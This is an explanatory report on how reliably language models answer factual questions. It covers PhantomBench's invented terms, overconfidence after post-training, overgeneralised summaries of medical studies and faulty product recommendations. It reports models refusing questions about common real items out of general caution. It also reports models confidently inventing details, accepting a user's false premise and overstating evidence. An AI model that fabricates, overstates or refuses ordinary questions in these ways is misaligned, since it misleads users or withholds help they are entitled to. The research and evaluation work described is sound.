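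Signals of this kind also exist in models from other developers. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an item as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and excluded the rest. They looked for internal signals that were active almost only for one group. One signal for unknown items worked across all four categories. It responded to the misspelling "Michael Joordan", to a film called *20 Angry Men* and to a Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine".

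Strengthening the unknown-item signal made the smaller Gemma decline to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown items, and it could make the model decline a question about a famous player too. Removing that signal's influence greatly reduced refusals, while strengthening the known-item signal reduced them only slightly. Refusal in Gemma therefore seems to depend mainly on a signal that something is unfamiliar, whereas in Anthropic's account of Claude, recognizing something plays a larger role by switching refusal off. Ferrando and colleagues found similar but weaker effects in the larger Gemma and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

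The tools used to find these signals were built for the pretrained version of Gemma, but the signals still controlled refusals in the finished assistant. Post-training therefore seems to have connected refusal to an existing signal. The unknown-item signal also interferes with recall by weakening the parts of the network that normally retrieve facts about a name.

Whether a model recognises a name is still only a rough guide to whether it knows the fact somebody wants. Ferrando and colleagues also found separate signals that predict wrong answers, which suggests that models have some information about their uncertainty beyond whether the name is familiar.

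### Sixty thousand things that don't exist

To check a model's answer about a minor engineer, somebody has to find a source, such as an obituary. *PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) avoids this difficulty by asking about things that don't exist, so any information a model supplies about them is invented. Its 62,411 items consist of 36,901 terms and 25,510 named things, such as festivals, elections and battles.

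The terms come from the real vocabulary of medicine, science and law. A program cut words into pieces and joined pieces from different words, turning "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule". It then replaced half the words in a real term with these blends or with words from other terms, so "nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry". For named things, it attached a distinctive phrase to a common pattern from the same category, so "Battle for" and "Wagner" became "Battle for Wagner".

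Jung and Gonen searched for each item in Dolma, a public collection of 3.4 billion documents, using four styles of capitalisation, and discarded any with an exact match. Something missing from Dolma could still exist, so they ran two more checks on part of the benchmark. Web searches suggested that 4.6% of the items existed, and 6.9% had close variants in real use, but leaving these out didn't change the findings. Two fluent English speakers also compared the inventions with rare real examples. The invented terms were about as plausible and specific as real ones, while the invented named things were plausible but vaguer.

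The benchmark's hallucination rate is the share of replies in which the model doesn't abstain, so a model that refuses every question gets a perfect score of zero. Gemini 2.5 Flash classified each reply as an abstention or not, and on a sample of 120 replies it agreed with four human annotators at least as well as they agreed with one another.

The rate leaves out some invented details, because a model can decline to answer and still add something false. Jung and Gonen examined 64 abstentions by hand and found false claims in 11, usually about related subjects the model had offered instead.

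The study tested 23 models, but only six small open ones answered questions about every item. The rest, including Google's Gemini models, answered questions about subsets of about 1,000 items. Among the six, Llama 3.1 8B had an average hallucination rate of 7.3% and Gemma 3 12B had one of 73.3%, although both are small general-purpose assistants. The two differ in design, training text and post-training, so the comparison can't identify the cause of the gap. But it does show that a model of this size doesn't have to invent things whenever it lacks information.

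### What the question takes for granted

Someone who asks where a term was discovered assumes that it exists, unlike someone who asks whether it exists. Jung and Gonen asked the models both kinds of question, along with questions about meaning and date. The table gives the hallucination rates of six models on invented terms.

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When did it originate? | Where was it discovered? |
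|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6% | 42% | 14% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 7% | 37% | 7% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 40% | 22% | 31% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4% | 55% | 55% | 73% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% | 69% | 85% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 5% | 9% | 4% | 3% |

When asked directly whether an invented term was real, Gemini 3.6 Flash almost never said yes, but when asked what the terms meant, it explained 42% of them. For about a third of the terms or more, whether the model invented anything depended on how the question was asked. The pattern was similar for named things, where the model confirmed the existence of 9% and explained the meaning of 31%. Gemini 3.6 Flash also invented more than its predecessor, 3.5 Flash, on every kind of question except whether a term exists.

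The Gemini models invented details more often for questions about meaning than for questions like "Where was it discovered?", which assume at least as firmly that something exists. Presupposition therefore can't account for the whole difference. Jung and Gonen suggest that questions about meaning leave room for many plausible answers, whereas a place or date has to be specific. Three looser questions, about a term's etymology, its applications and its closest relatives, also led to more invention than questions about dates and places.

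Some of the invented terms also have an obvious reading. In "levamisole dermatitis", for example, levamisole is a real drug and dermatitis is inflammation of the skin, so a model can sensibly infer that the phrase means a skin reaction to the drug. Jung and Gonen count such a reading as an abstention if the model presents it as a guess, and presumably as a hallucination if it doesn't. The 42% may therefore include some replies that a doctor would find reasonable apart from their failure to warn that the term isn't established.

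Reasoning more before answering helped at least one model. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, explained 55% of the terms at its low reasoning setting and 41% at the medium one, and its rate on questions about place fell from 73% to 44%. These rates exclude attempts that reached the length limit before finishing, which were more common at higher settings. But the reasoning models in the test invented more than most of the others, so the amount of reasoning isn't the only factor.

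### From invented terms to rare real ones

People seldom ask about non-existent subjects such as entermolecule chemistry, so the benchmark is useful to them only if models treat rare real subjects in much the same way. Jung and Gonen tested this with eight models, nearly all of them small. They classed real items as rare if they had no more than 15 matches in the Dolma text corpus, and as common if they had at least 500. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and kind of item, the correlation between abstention rates for non-existent and rare items was 0.78, compared with 0.31 for non-existent and common items.

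The models also declined to answer in similar ways when asked about rare and non-existent items, such as by expressing uncertainty or suggesting a typing error. For common items, they more often said that the item existed but declined to give the requested detail. Some of those refusals are correct, because many real concepts have no place of discovery.

A correlation of 0.78 means that the combinations of model and question with more abstention on invented items tend to have more abstention on rare ones. The two rates can still differ, and the correlation doesn't measure accuracy. Unlike an answer about an imaginary disease, an answer about a rare one can be right, so PhantomBench indicates how readily a model will answer questions about unfamiliar subjects, but not how often those answers will be false.

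Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B abstained most reliably when asked about invented items, but they also tended to refuse more questions about common real ones. Part of their good result may come from general caution, which would frustrate somebody with an ordinary question. A useful model has to distinguish invented items from common real ones, and several of the other models did so reasonably well.

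Larger models and those with specialist training don't always invent less. Within the Qwen 3 family, models generally invented less as they grew to 14 billion parameters, but the 32-billion-parameter version invented more than the 14-billion one. A medical version of Gemma hallucinated on 47% of questions about invented medical terms, compared with 90% for the general version. But medical and legal versions of Mistral both did worse than the general version, and the legal one answered 90% of questions about invented legal terms.

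Kalai and colleagues give one reason why having more information can make it harder for a model to abstain. A small model that has learned no Māori can easily decline a question in that language, but a model that has learned some has to estimate whether it has learned enough to answer. The invented terms may pose a similar problem for larger and specialist models, which are more likely to have learned the real pieces that make up those terms. Jung and Gonen did not test this explanation.

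### How post-training affects guessing

Post-training can teach a model to decline to answer. Ferrando and colleagues note that Google added examples of refusals to Gemma 2's training and reported better factual accuracy as a result. They also note that Meta documented a similar step for Llama 3.1. But post-training can also make a model more certain of its wrong answers.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, compared five open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, before and after post-training. The models answered 22,267 quiz questions, more than half of them from PopQA, the set built to include obscure subjects. For each answer, the researchers averaged the probabilities the model had given to its own words, using a geometric mean. They counted a wrong answer as a confident error if this average was at least 95%.

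| Model | Confident errors before post-training | After | Share of confident answers that were wrong, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 4%, 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 3%, 26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 596 | 3%, 11% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 3%, 11% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 4%, 23% |

The models became more confident overall, so their confident right answers increased as well. The last column accounts for this because it is calculated from the counts of both right and wrong answers. Before post-training, an average probability of 95% reliably indicated a right answer. Afterwards, between a tenth and a quarter of such answers were wrong. These errors were most common for subjects with between 10 and 10,000 Wikipedia views a month, which is consistent with the idea that partly familiar subjects are the riskiest.

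Confident errors increased after post-training, but the size of the increase is less clear. Huang and colleagues report a 35-fold increase for Qwen3-8B in this comparison and a tenfold increase in another, from 92 confident errors to 924. The second comparison tested whether the chat format, the markers that divide a conversation into turns, was responsible. Without that format, the post-trained model still made 378 confident errors, about four times as many as the original.

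Post-training makes the network itself more overconfident, and the chat format accounts for much of the rest of the increase in confident errors. Without the chat format, about half of the extra errors remained in Mistral-7B, a third in Qwen3-8B and 15% in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Huang and colleagues conclude that the changed network accounts for most of the increase, but their counts support a weaker claim. People who use an assistant get both the changed network and the chat format.

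Kalai and colleagues reproduce similar evidence from a larger model, GPT-4. OpenAI's measurements on multiple-choice questions show that the model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards answers with high scores. These measurements, like those of Huang and colleagues, concern the model's internal probabilities and don't show how confident its answers sound. A model can choose a false answer with 95% probability and still add a cautious phrase. Neither comparison measures how often post-training makes a model guess when it would otherwise have abstained.

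Huang and colleagues attribute part of the effect to a common training method called direct preference optimisation. The model trains on pairs of answers in which one is preferred, and learns to make that answer more probable relative to the other. The standard method does not limit how large this difference can grow, so repeated training can keep pushing the model towards a particular answer even when the model has no information to support it.

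They tried capping the gap based on how uncertain the model is. In Mistral-7B, after several passes through the training data, this produced up to 35.3% fewer confident errors than the standard method, with no loss on the reasoning tests they ran. The reduction was 850 errors, which implies that about 1,560 remained, compared with 97 in the original model.

The cap makes some wrong answers less certain, but it does not reward a model for declining to answer. The scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues, which gives one point for a right answer, none for abstaining and a deduction for an error, could do that if developers used it as a training reward. If the deduction were too small, guessing would still score better on average than abstaining, and if it were too large, the model would learn to refuse questions that it usually gets right.

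## How reliable are overviews and explanations of familiar subjects?

The main points about photosynthesis recur in thousands of textbooks, lessons and web pages, so training reinforces them in many different wordings. The model can also select what to include in an overview. If it has no firm information about who discovered something, it can leave the discoverer out and still give a good answer.

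### General statements have fewer ways to be wrong

A short explanation of photosynthesis can do without dates, figures or people:

> Plants use light energy to turn water and carbon dioxide into sugar, and they give off oxygen. The green pigment chlorophyll absorbs the light.

This makes about five claims: light supplies the energy, water and carbon dioxide go in, sugar comes out, oxygen comes out, and chlorophyll absorbs the light. A more detailed version covers the same ground:

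> Plants use light energy to turn water and carbon dioxide into sugar, and they give off oxygen. Jan Ingenhousz demonstrated the role of light in 1779. The green pigment chlorophyll absorbs the light, and its main form absorbs most strongly at wavelengths of about 430 and 660 nanometres. Pierre-Joseph Pelletier and Joseph-Bienaimé Caventou isolated chlorophyll in 1817. Melvin Calvin won the 1961 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for tracing how plants take up carbon dioxide.

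Suppose a short explanation of photosynthesis makes about five general claims, and a longer version adds ten details: four names, three years, two wavelengths and a prize. To use invented rates, if a model gets each general claim right 99.5% of the time and each detail right 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, the short version will be free of error about 98% of the time and the long one only about 58%. Some errors also matter more than others. A reader can understand photosynthesis despite learning the wrong year for Ingenhousz, but not if they learn that the process gives off carbon dioxide.

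### Overviews written from memory

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) supports part of this argument. In its tests, models wrote long answers about broad concepts, specific objects such as people or places, and the lives of notable individuals. OpenAI's o3 model then listed the factual claims in each answer and checked them on the web. The chart *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* shows the share of claims that were wrong when the models had no web access. For the version of GPT-5 that reasons before answering, this was 1.1% for concepts, 1.4% for objects and 3.7% for biographies. For o3 itself, it was 5.9%, 7.9% and 24.2%. All seven models in the chart had their lowest error rates on concepts and their highest on biographies.

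If an answer made 30 claims and errors were independent, GPT-5's error rates would mean a 28% chance of at least one error in an answer about a concept and a 68% chance in a biography. Without web access, the same version of GPT-5 answered 40% of the questions in SimpleQA wrongly. A model writing about a concept can keep to what it has learned well, whereas a quiz question requires one particular fact.

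The difference may be partly because some of the people were less well known than the concepts. A loosely worded claim about a concept is also easier for a checker to accept.

In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had language models, chiefly GPT-5-mini, write about 1.3 million whole encyclopedia articles from memory. They checked samples claim by claim against Wikipedia, much as in the test of rivers, disasters and cars, but counted contradicted and unsettled claims separately. For the 1,000 subjects with the most-edited Wikipedia pages, Wikipedia supported 86.0% of the claims, contradicted 0.8% and left 13.3% unsettled. The supported share is close to what Braslavski and colleagues found for GPT-5 on well-known disasters, and somewhat higher than what they found for rivers and cars.

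Grokipedia, the AI-written encyclopedia from Elon Musk's company xAI, did slightly worse on the same subjects, with 79.1% of claims supported and 1.8% contradicted. Its articles were also more than three times as long, so they probably contain many more errors in total. Reference works written by people contain errors too. Experts who once checked samples of Wikipedia and Encyclopaedia Britannica found about the same number in each, according to *The Most Important Laboratory for Social Scientific and Computing Research in History* (2026), an overview of research on Wikipedia.

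### Comparisons with experts

*Machines in the Margins* (2025), a review of automated writing for Wikipedia, found only three studies in which experts reviewed the output. One of the better comparisons involves a different kind of overview, the literature synthesis, which combines the findings of many scientific papers on a question. OpenScholar, a system from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, searches 45 million open-access papers and writes an answer from the passages it retrieves. UW-Madison Data Science's *OpenScholar* reports that the comparison used 16 raters, all with PhD-level expertise.

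In *OpenScholar* (2024), raters compared OpenScholar's answers with 108 written by experts. They preferred OpenScholar's answers 70% of the time when it used GPT-4o and 51% of the time when it used a small model trained for the purpose. They preferred answers from ChatGPT on its own only 31% of the time, largely because those answers covered too little, according to Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’*. OpenScholar's access to papers therefore seems to have made much of the difference.

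The raters' preference doesn't show that OpenScholar was more accurate than the experts. Answers from its two versions averaged 706 and 1,447 words, compared with 424 for the experts' answers, and the researchers attribute its advantage mainly to greater breadth and depth. Experts might have matched that breadth and depth if they had been free to write 1,400 words. The researchers say that such systems cannot fully automate the synthesis of scientific literature (Nature Asia, 2026).

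AI systems can write well by Wikipedia's standards and still leave out most of the facts in a human-written article. *Wiki Live Challenge* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven AI systems with web search on the subjects of 100 Wikipedia articles that volunteers had created in 2025 and that had passed the site's "Good Article" review. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared each AI article with the human one on 39 writing criteria drawn from Wikipedia's guidelines. Google's Gemini 3 Pro research system scored 58% against the human articles on writing, but covered only 29% of the facts in them. No system covered more than 31%.

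In the article on parasitic ants, which Wang and colleagues examined more closely, every system covered the general definitions but none gave the precise figures, such as gene counts. We would expect this from the two versions of the photosynthesis paragraph. Low coverage isn't necessarily a fault, since two good articles can include different facts. But between 8% and 25% of the systems' statements also conflicted with Wikipedia, many times the rate in LLMpedia. Different checking methods may explain part of that gap, and so may the subjects, since a subject that had no Wikipedia page until 2025 is rarely familiar.

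### Summaries that claim more than the study did

Summarising a supplied text requires much less recall, because the text contains the facts. Newer models seldom invent anything when summarising one. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) tested models with questions about cancer papers supplied to them. It reports no inventions or distortions in 75 answers from GPT-5 or in 75 from Gemini 2.5 Pro, although both models left material out.

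A summary can avoid invention and still go beyond its source. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, collected 4,900 summaries by ten models of 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it did at least one of three things:

- It described a whole category ("patients benefit") instead of the people studied.
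- It put a result in the present tense.
- It recommended an action.

They then compared the summaries with the originals.

One trial found that weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Meta's Llama 3.3 restated this as a claim that the drug is an "effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. It left out the doses, the 26 weeks and the comparison with a placebo, and added a general assurance of safety.

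Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already had a generalised conclusion. The table shows how many of the summaries had one, both with a plain request for a summary and with an added instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Plain request | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Subtracting the original 20 gives the range of 26% to 73% that Peters and Chin-Yee report for DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3. The instruction to be accurate increased the number of generalised summaries for every model in the table except Claude. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude because its summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. This recommendation has weaker support for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which produced 40 generalised summaries on the plain request, compared with 41 for ChatGPT-4.5,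 whose difference from the originals only just reached significance.

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with experts who summarise medical articles for NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors. The odds of a generalised conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. But those experts write for other experts, and people in general are less careful. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of research that evaluates AI, estimates that 52.5% of abstracts stretch a finding about particular models into a claim about AI as a whole.

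These counts measure how broad a conclusion is, and a broader conclusion may still be true. Changing "coffee did not increase" to "coffee does not increase" counts just as much as calling a drug safe. Peters and Chin-Yee took the original wording as the standard and didn't judge whether the evidence justified the broader claim. That standard is reasonable when someone has asked only for a summary.

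### The same problem in newer models

*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) found a similar problem in models from 2026. The systems it tested searched for their own sources and wrote long reports from them, so the study isn't a replication. For each main conclusion, one AI agent searched the report's cited documents for supporting evidence, and another searched for evidence that limited or contradicted it. A judging model then scored from 1 to 5 how far the conclusion overstated the evidence as a whole.

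Singha Roy and colleagues consider a conclusion materially misleading if it scores 3 or more. On the largest of the four sets of questions, 27% of GPT 5.6 Sol's conclusions scored that high, compared with 52% for Claude Opus 5.5, 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. Claude had an advantage in the earlier study but not on this task. The exact rates are uncertain because a human annotator agreed with the judging model on only 62% of the conclusions it had flagged.

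Singha Roy and colleagues saw the problem most clearly in a few kinds of request, among them requests for an overview of a topic. A system would merge several results into one conclusion, or extend a single finding to the whole subject. Comparisons such as "which approach is more promising?" led to similar problems, because they push a model to choose one option without stating the conditions.

The systems draw misleading conclusions partly because they read so little. Sonnet 5 opened only 2% of the documents it cited and otherwise relied on search results. When Singha Roy and colleagues gave it the full documents and told it to match its claims to the evidence, the share of misleading conclusions fell from 61% to 25%. Either change alone helped much less. In the 2025 study, a general request to avoid inaccuracies backfired, so the wording of the instruction probably matters as well as the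 model.

### Explaining a claim and judging it

A model can explain why a claim would be true even when the claim is false. If someone asks why emotional advertising increases sales, the model will give a plausible explanation based on attention and memory. Those mechanisms may be real even if emotional advertising doesn't increase sales.

In *Unstable Intelligence*, Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT whether each of 719 hypotheses from business research papers was true or false. They asked about each one ten times in identical words. GPT-3.5 agreed with the papers' findings 76.5% of the time in 2024, and GPT-5 mini agreed 80% of the time in 2025. But for hypotheses that the research had not supported, GPT-5 mini was right only 16.4% of the time, because it called most of them true.

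GPT-5 mini's overall score of 80% is at most slightly better than the score from answering "true" every time. Even if it had been right about every supported hypothesis, a score of 80% would mean that at most 24% of the hypotheses were unsupported, so always answering "true" would have scored at least 76%. Cicek and colleagues instead adjusted for chance by assuming that a guesser gets half the answers right, which gave an "effective" accuracy of 60%.

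Repeating a question to check the answer would have revealed inconsistent answers for only about half of the hypotheses that GPT-5 mini got wrong at least once. The model got 72.9% of the 719 hypotheses right in all ten attempts, and its answers varied on 13.2%. For the other 13.9%, about 100 hypotheses, it gave the same wrong answer every time.

ChatGPT did worst on hypotheses in which one factor changes the effect of another, for example that an advertisement works only on people who already know the brand. The summaries of medical research also tended to leave out such conditions.

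The study has no human comparison, and a business scholar who hadn't read the papers might also expect most published hypotheses to hold. Cicek and colleagues scored only the verdicts, so they didn't measure how good an accompanying explanation would have been. They also used small or old models. Washington State University's announcement, *AI gets a D*, nevertheless presented a result about two free versions of ChatGPT as a grade for AI in general.

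### Errors that an overview can hide

Lost qualifications are hard to notice because the remaining sentence reads well and often cites a real source. *ScientistCrew* (2026) describes a hand check of five AI-written research papers. The numbers were almost always right, and the errors that the system's own checks missed were claims about a wider class of methods or settings than the experiments had covered.

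Checking each statement in an article does not reveal what the article omits. Saeed and Razniewski point out that their method measures whether evidence supports each statement, so an article can score well while being incomplete or unbalanced. They demonstrated this by telling models to write from a left-leaning, conservative or neutral point of view. In articles about Dutch colonisation in Southeast Asia, the left-leaning versions used more words such as "exploitation" and "plunder", and the conservative ones used more words about development. Precision, calculated here without the claims that Wikipedia could neither confirm nor refute, differed by no more than 3.6 percentage points between points of view. Someone who read only one version would have had little reason to suspect that the emphasis could have been different.

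False balance means giving two positions equal weight when the evidence strongly favours one. A claim-by-claim check won't catch this either if the overview describes both positions correctly. Singha Roy and colleagues cite DeepTRACE, an audit in which AI research systems made the opposite mistake and gave one-sided answers to debated questions.

Popular misconceptions are a problem because they recur in many sources, just as the main points of photosynthesis do. Many books and websites explain an aircraft's lift by saying that air has to travel faster over the curved top of the wing to meet the air from below at the back edge. Nothing makes the two streams meet, and the upper one normally arrives first. A model may repeat the wrong explanation because it is so common, although corrections are now common too. Readers are less likely to notice this kind of error, even in a familiar subject,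 because they may have learned the same mistake at school.

Overviews of familiar subjects are probably more accurate claim by claim, but their remaining errors are harder to see. OpenAI's error rates support the first point, but they don't measure omissions. The two effects are hardest to separate when the subject is obscure, such as a small canal company. When Saeed and Razniewski drew subjects at random from an encyclopedia written by GPT-5-mini, 43% had no Wikipedia article. For those that had one, Wikipedia contradicted only 1.2% of the claims but could not settle 30.5%, more than twice the share for the most-edited subjects. Their paper attributes the unsettled claims mainly to gaps in the reference sources. A companion paper, *LLMPEDIA* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026), concedes that these claims could be either little-known facts or plausible inventions.

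## Why are recommendations harder than explanations?

A recommendation has to name particular products, people or courses of action and put one of them first, so the model can't stay general where it is unsure, as it can in an overview.

### Five steps in a recommendation

When someone asks a chatbot to recommend a laptop for editing video while travelling, for example, a good answer requires five steps, and the chatbot can fail at any of them.

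| Step | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Name options that exist | The chatbot combines parts of real product names into a laptop that nobody makes |
| Know their present state | The laptop has gone off sale, costs more now or no longer receives security updates |
| Compare their quality | The chatbot repeats the manufacturer's claims because it has no test results |
| Learn what the person needs | It never finds out the budget or which editing software the buyer uses |
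| Rank the options | It has the right facts but puts a low price ahead of a battery that lasts the journey |

Recommending books and papers that do not exist is also a failure at the first step. Explaining photosynthesis avoids most of these problems because the process doesn't change from month to month and much the same explanation suits most readers.

The number of things a chatbot has to get right also grows quickly. Suppose it lists five laptops, and each has to be on sale, within budget and able to run the editing software. If the chatbot has a 95% chance of being right about each condition and its errors are independent, the chance that all fifteen conditions hold is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%.

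Real errors share causes, so they are not independent. If the training text is a year old, all the prices may be out of date. If the chatbot has assumed the wrong editing software, all five laptops may fail for the same reason. In the extreme case, the five laptops always pass or fail each condition together. The chance of a faultless list then rises to 0.95³, or about 86%, although the average number of errors stays the same.

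Errors that occur together are worse for a buyer who needs only one suitable laptop, because a long list then gives less protection than it seems to. The chance that all five laptops are unsuitable is 14%, compared with about 6 in 100,000 if the errors were independent.

### Products that failed laboratory tests

Consumer organisations buy and test products, which gives an outside standard for the third step, comparing quality. In *AI told us to buy these 8 products*, Morgan describes how the British organisation Which? asked the free version of ChatGPT for recommendations in 20 product categories. It used three kinds of prompt in each category: one with no price, one with a price limit and one that asked for a particular feature. Which?'s experts thought fewer than half of the searches they analysed produced a good set of recommendations.

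The eight worst picks were bad for different reasons. ChatGPT relied on out-of-date information when it recommended the Google Pixel 4a, a phone whose guaranteed security updates had ended in August 2023. It also recommended a Joie child car seat that had passed the regulatory tests but had done badly in Which?'s frontal crash test, which uses higher speeds and forces. A model can use that result only if its training text or a web search includes it.

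When asked for fitness trackers with accurate step tracking, ChatGPT included one that scored one star out of five for measuring distance from steps. It also responded to a request for printers under £200 with one that costs about £108 a year in ink. The prompt hadn't mentioned running costs, so ChatGPT had to infer that most buyers care about them.

Morgan asked ChatGPT why it had recommended a soundbar that scored 45% in the tests. It replied that the soundbar was "generally well-regarded" for its size, ease of use and sound. One would expect this answer from a model that has learned how people and shops describe products, and such descriptions are often more positive than laboratory test results.

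CHOICE's *Can you trust AI to recommend products?* describes a similar check that the Australian organisation ran in October 2024. CHOICE asked the free versions of ChatGPT and Meta AI for five good products in several household categories. ChatGPT praised the suction of a robot vacuum cleaner that scored 25% for removing pet hair from carpet. Meta AI recommended a bassinet and a portable cot that had failed CHOICE's safety tests. Some answers named a brand without a model, or a model that is hard to buy in Australia.

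CHOICE also asked the chatbots where their recommendations came from. ChatGPT listed manufacturers, social media, forums and commercial comparison sites, and Meta AI named retailers' own websites. These replies are weak evidence of the actual sources, because a model answering from memory has no record of which pages shaped its answer and may give a plausible list instead.

Both organisations sell advice that competes with chatbots, and Which? also earns commission when readers follow its links to shops. They published their worst examples, so a shopper can't tell how common such examples are. Which? gives average scores for two lists, 53% for soundbars and 58% for cordless vacuum cleaners, but not the average for all the products it has tested, so it is unclear whether ChatGPT did better than somebody choosing at random.

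Laboratory results can also be disputed. The makers of the bassinet had its mattress retested at an accredited laboratory, where it passed, and the shop that sells the cot produced its own passing reports. CHOICE stood by its results. The chatbots in both tests are now old, so the tests are more useful for showing how recommendations fail than for estimating how often they fail today.

### Forty consumer questions

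Which?'s *ChatGPT and Gemini among AI tools giving risky consumer advice* describes a September 2025 test that covered a broader range of advice and used a fuller method. Researchers put 40 questions about money, law, health and travel to six AI tools, using a clean browser each time. Experts, including staff from Which?'s money and legal helplines, marked the answers for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and "ethical responsibility", which mainly meant giving suitable warnings.

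| Tool | Overall score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Perplexity | 71 |
| Google AI Overviews | 70 |
| Gemini | 69 |
| Copilot | 68 |
| ChatGPT | 64 |
| Meta AI | 55 |

An accurate answer could lose marks for being unclear or lacking a warning, so a score of 64 does not mean that 64% of the answers were correct. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, appeared for only 28 of the 40 questions, so their score covers only those 28. Which? did not list model versions, but OpenAI named GPT-5 as ChatGPT's latest default model in its reply to the findings.

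Some questions contained a deliberate mistake. One asked how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance in an ISA, a British tax-free savings account, although the allowance is £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot advised on investing the full £25,000, which could have led the saver to break the tax rules. Gemini, Perplexity and Meta AI corrected the figure, even though Meta AI had the lowest score overall.

Laughlin's *Can you trust AI?* describes the same test in more detail. He found the tools very useful for basic research, because they read the web and produced digestible summaries, but their advice often left out the conditions under which a rule applies. For example, some British broadband providers have signed a voluntary code that lets customers leave without penalty if speeds fall below what was promised. ChatGPT, AI Overviews and Meta AI did not account for providers that haven't signed it,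 and the last two told customers they could leave any contract free of charge.

Summaries of medical research also omit qualifying conditions, but a customer who follows the broadband advice may be charged for leaving their contract early.

Some disagreements with the experts were about judgement rather than fact. Gemini suggested withholding money from a builder who had done a bad job. Which? advises against this because it can cause a deadlock or put the customer in breach of contract. Whether withholding money is worth the risk depends on the contract and how much the customer still owes.

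### Lists that change with every request

People who ask an AI for the same recommendations twice rarely get the same list. In January 2026, Rand Fishkin of SparkToro, which makes market research software, and Patrick O'Donnell of Gumshoe.ai, which tracks how brands appear in AI answers, published a study of this. Search Engine Land's *AI recommendation lists repeat less than 1% of the time* reports that 600 volunteers put 12 prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI. The volunteers ran the prompts 2,961 times in total, according to Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query*. The chance of getting the same list of brands twice was below 1 in 100, and about 1 in 1,000 for the same list in the same order.

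Assistants choose their words partly at random, so some variation is normal, and a low rate of exact repetition is weak evidence of poor quality. Suppose ten products are equally good and a chatbot picks five at random. There are 252 possible sets of five, so two lists will match only once in 252 attempts on average, even though all the lists are equally good.

The brands varied less than the lists did. In some categories, such as hospitals and consumer brands, certain names appeared in 60% to 90% of the answers. When volunteers wrote their own requests for headphones, hardly any two were worded alike, but Bose, Sony, Apple and Sennheiser appeared in most of the answers. Lists were more stable in small markets, such as regional services, than in huge ones, such as novels.

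Variation between runs becomes a fault when people treat the order of a list as information. Somebody who buys the first laptop listed might well have bought a different one if they had asked a minute later. Variation also matters more when the options differ greatly in quality, because one list may include a dangerous car seat and the next may not. Even without variation, a chatbot can give the same poor recommendation every time, just as GPT-5 mini repeated some of its wrong verdicts on business hypotheses.

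### Does popularity count as evidence of quality?

A model's training data has far more text about Sony than about a small headphone maker, so the model is more likely to name Sony regardless of which makes better headphones. This tendency, called popularity bias, is hard to measure from lists of recommendations alone because good products also tend to become popular.

ConsumerAffairs reports that the marketing agency Fractl examined 11,573 AI answers across 15 industries and found that 85% of recommendations went to brands outside the industry's top five. This result is compatible with a considerable bias towards market leaders. In an industry with 100 brands, a model that chose among all of them equally would give the top five only 5% of its recommendations, and a 15% share would be three times that.

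An experiment can separate popularity from quality by changing only a listing's popularity claims. In *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave AI models 200 shopping queries, each with a few products to choose from, usually five. One product met every requirement in the query, and the weaker ones each missed one. The researchers then added a label such as "Amazon's Choice", "#1 Best Seller" or "Viral on TikTok" to one of the weaker products and asked again.

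| Model | Right choice without the label | With the label on a weaker product |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.5% | 62.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 84.0% | 55.5% |
| GPT-4o | 86.0% | 66.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.5% | 71.0% |

The drops in accuracy range from 18.5 to 28.5 percentage points. (The paper lists Gemini 3 Pro's drop as 24.5, which doesn't match the accuracies it reports.) Their exact size is uncertain because Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without an added label varied between 72% and 94% across the shopping comparisons.

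The benchmark's standard for a correct choice is also sometimes debatable. In one example, the query was for a stainless steel deep frying pan. DeepSeek-R1 first chose a 12-inch pan with three bonded layers of metal, which the benchmark counts as correct. When another pan was labeled "Amazon's Choice" and "Best Seller", the model switched to it and cited the labels in its reasoning. But the second pan was 5.5 inches deep and its name included "Deep Frying Pan", so many cooks would have preferred it even without the labels. The switch still shows that the labels influenced the model, whichever pan is better.

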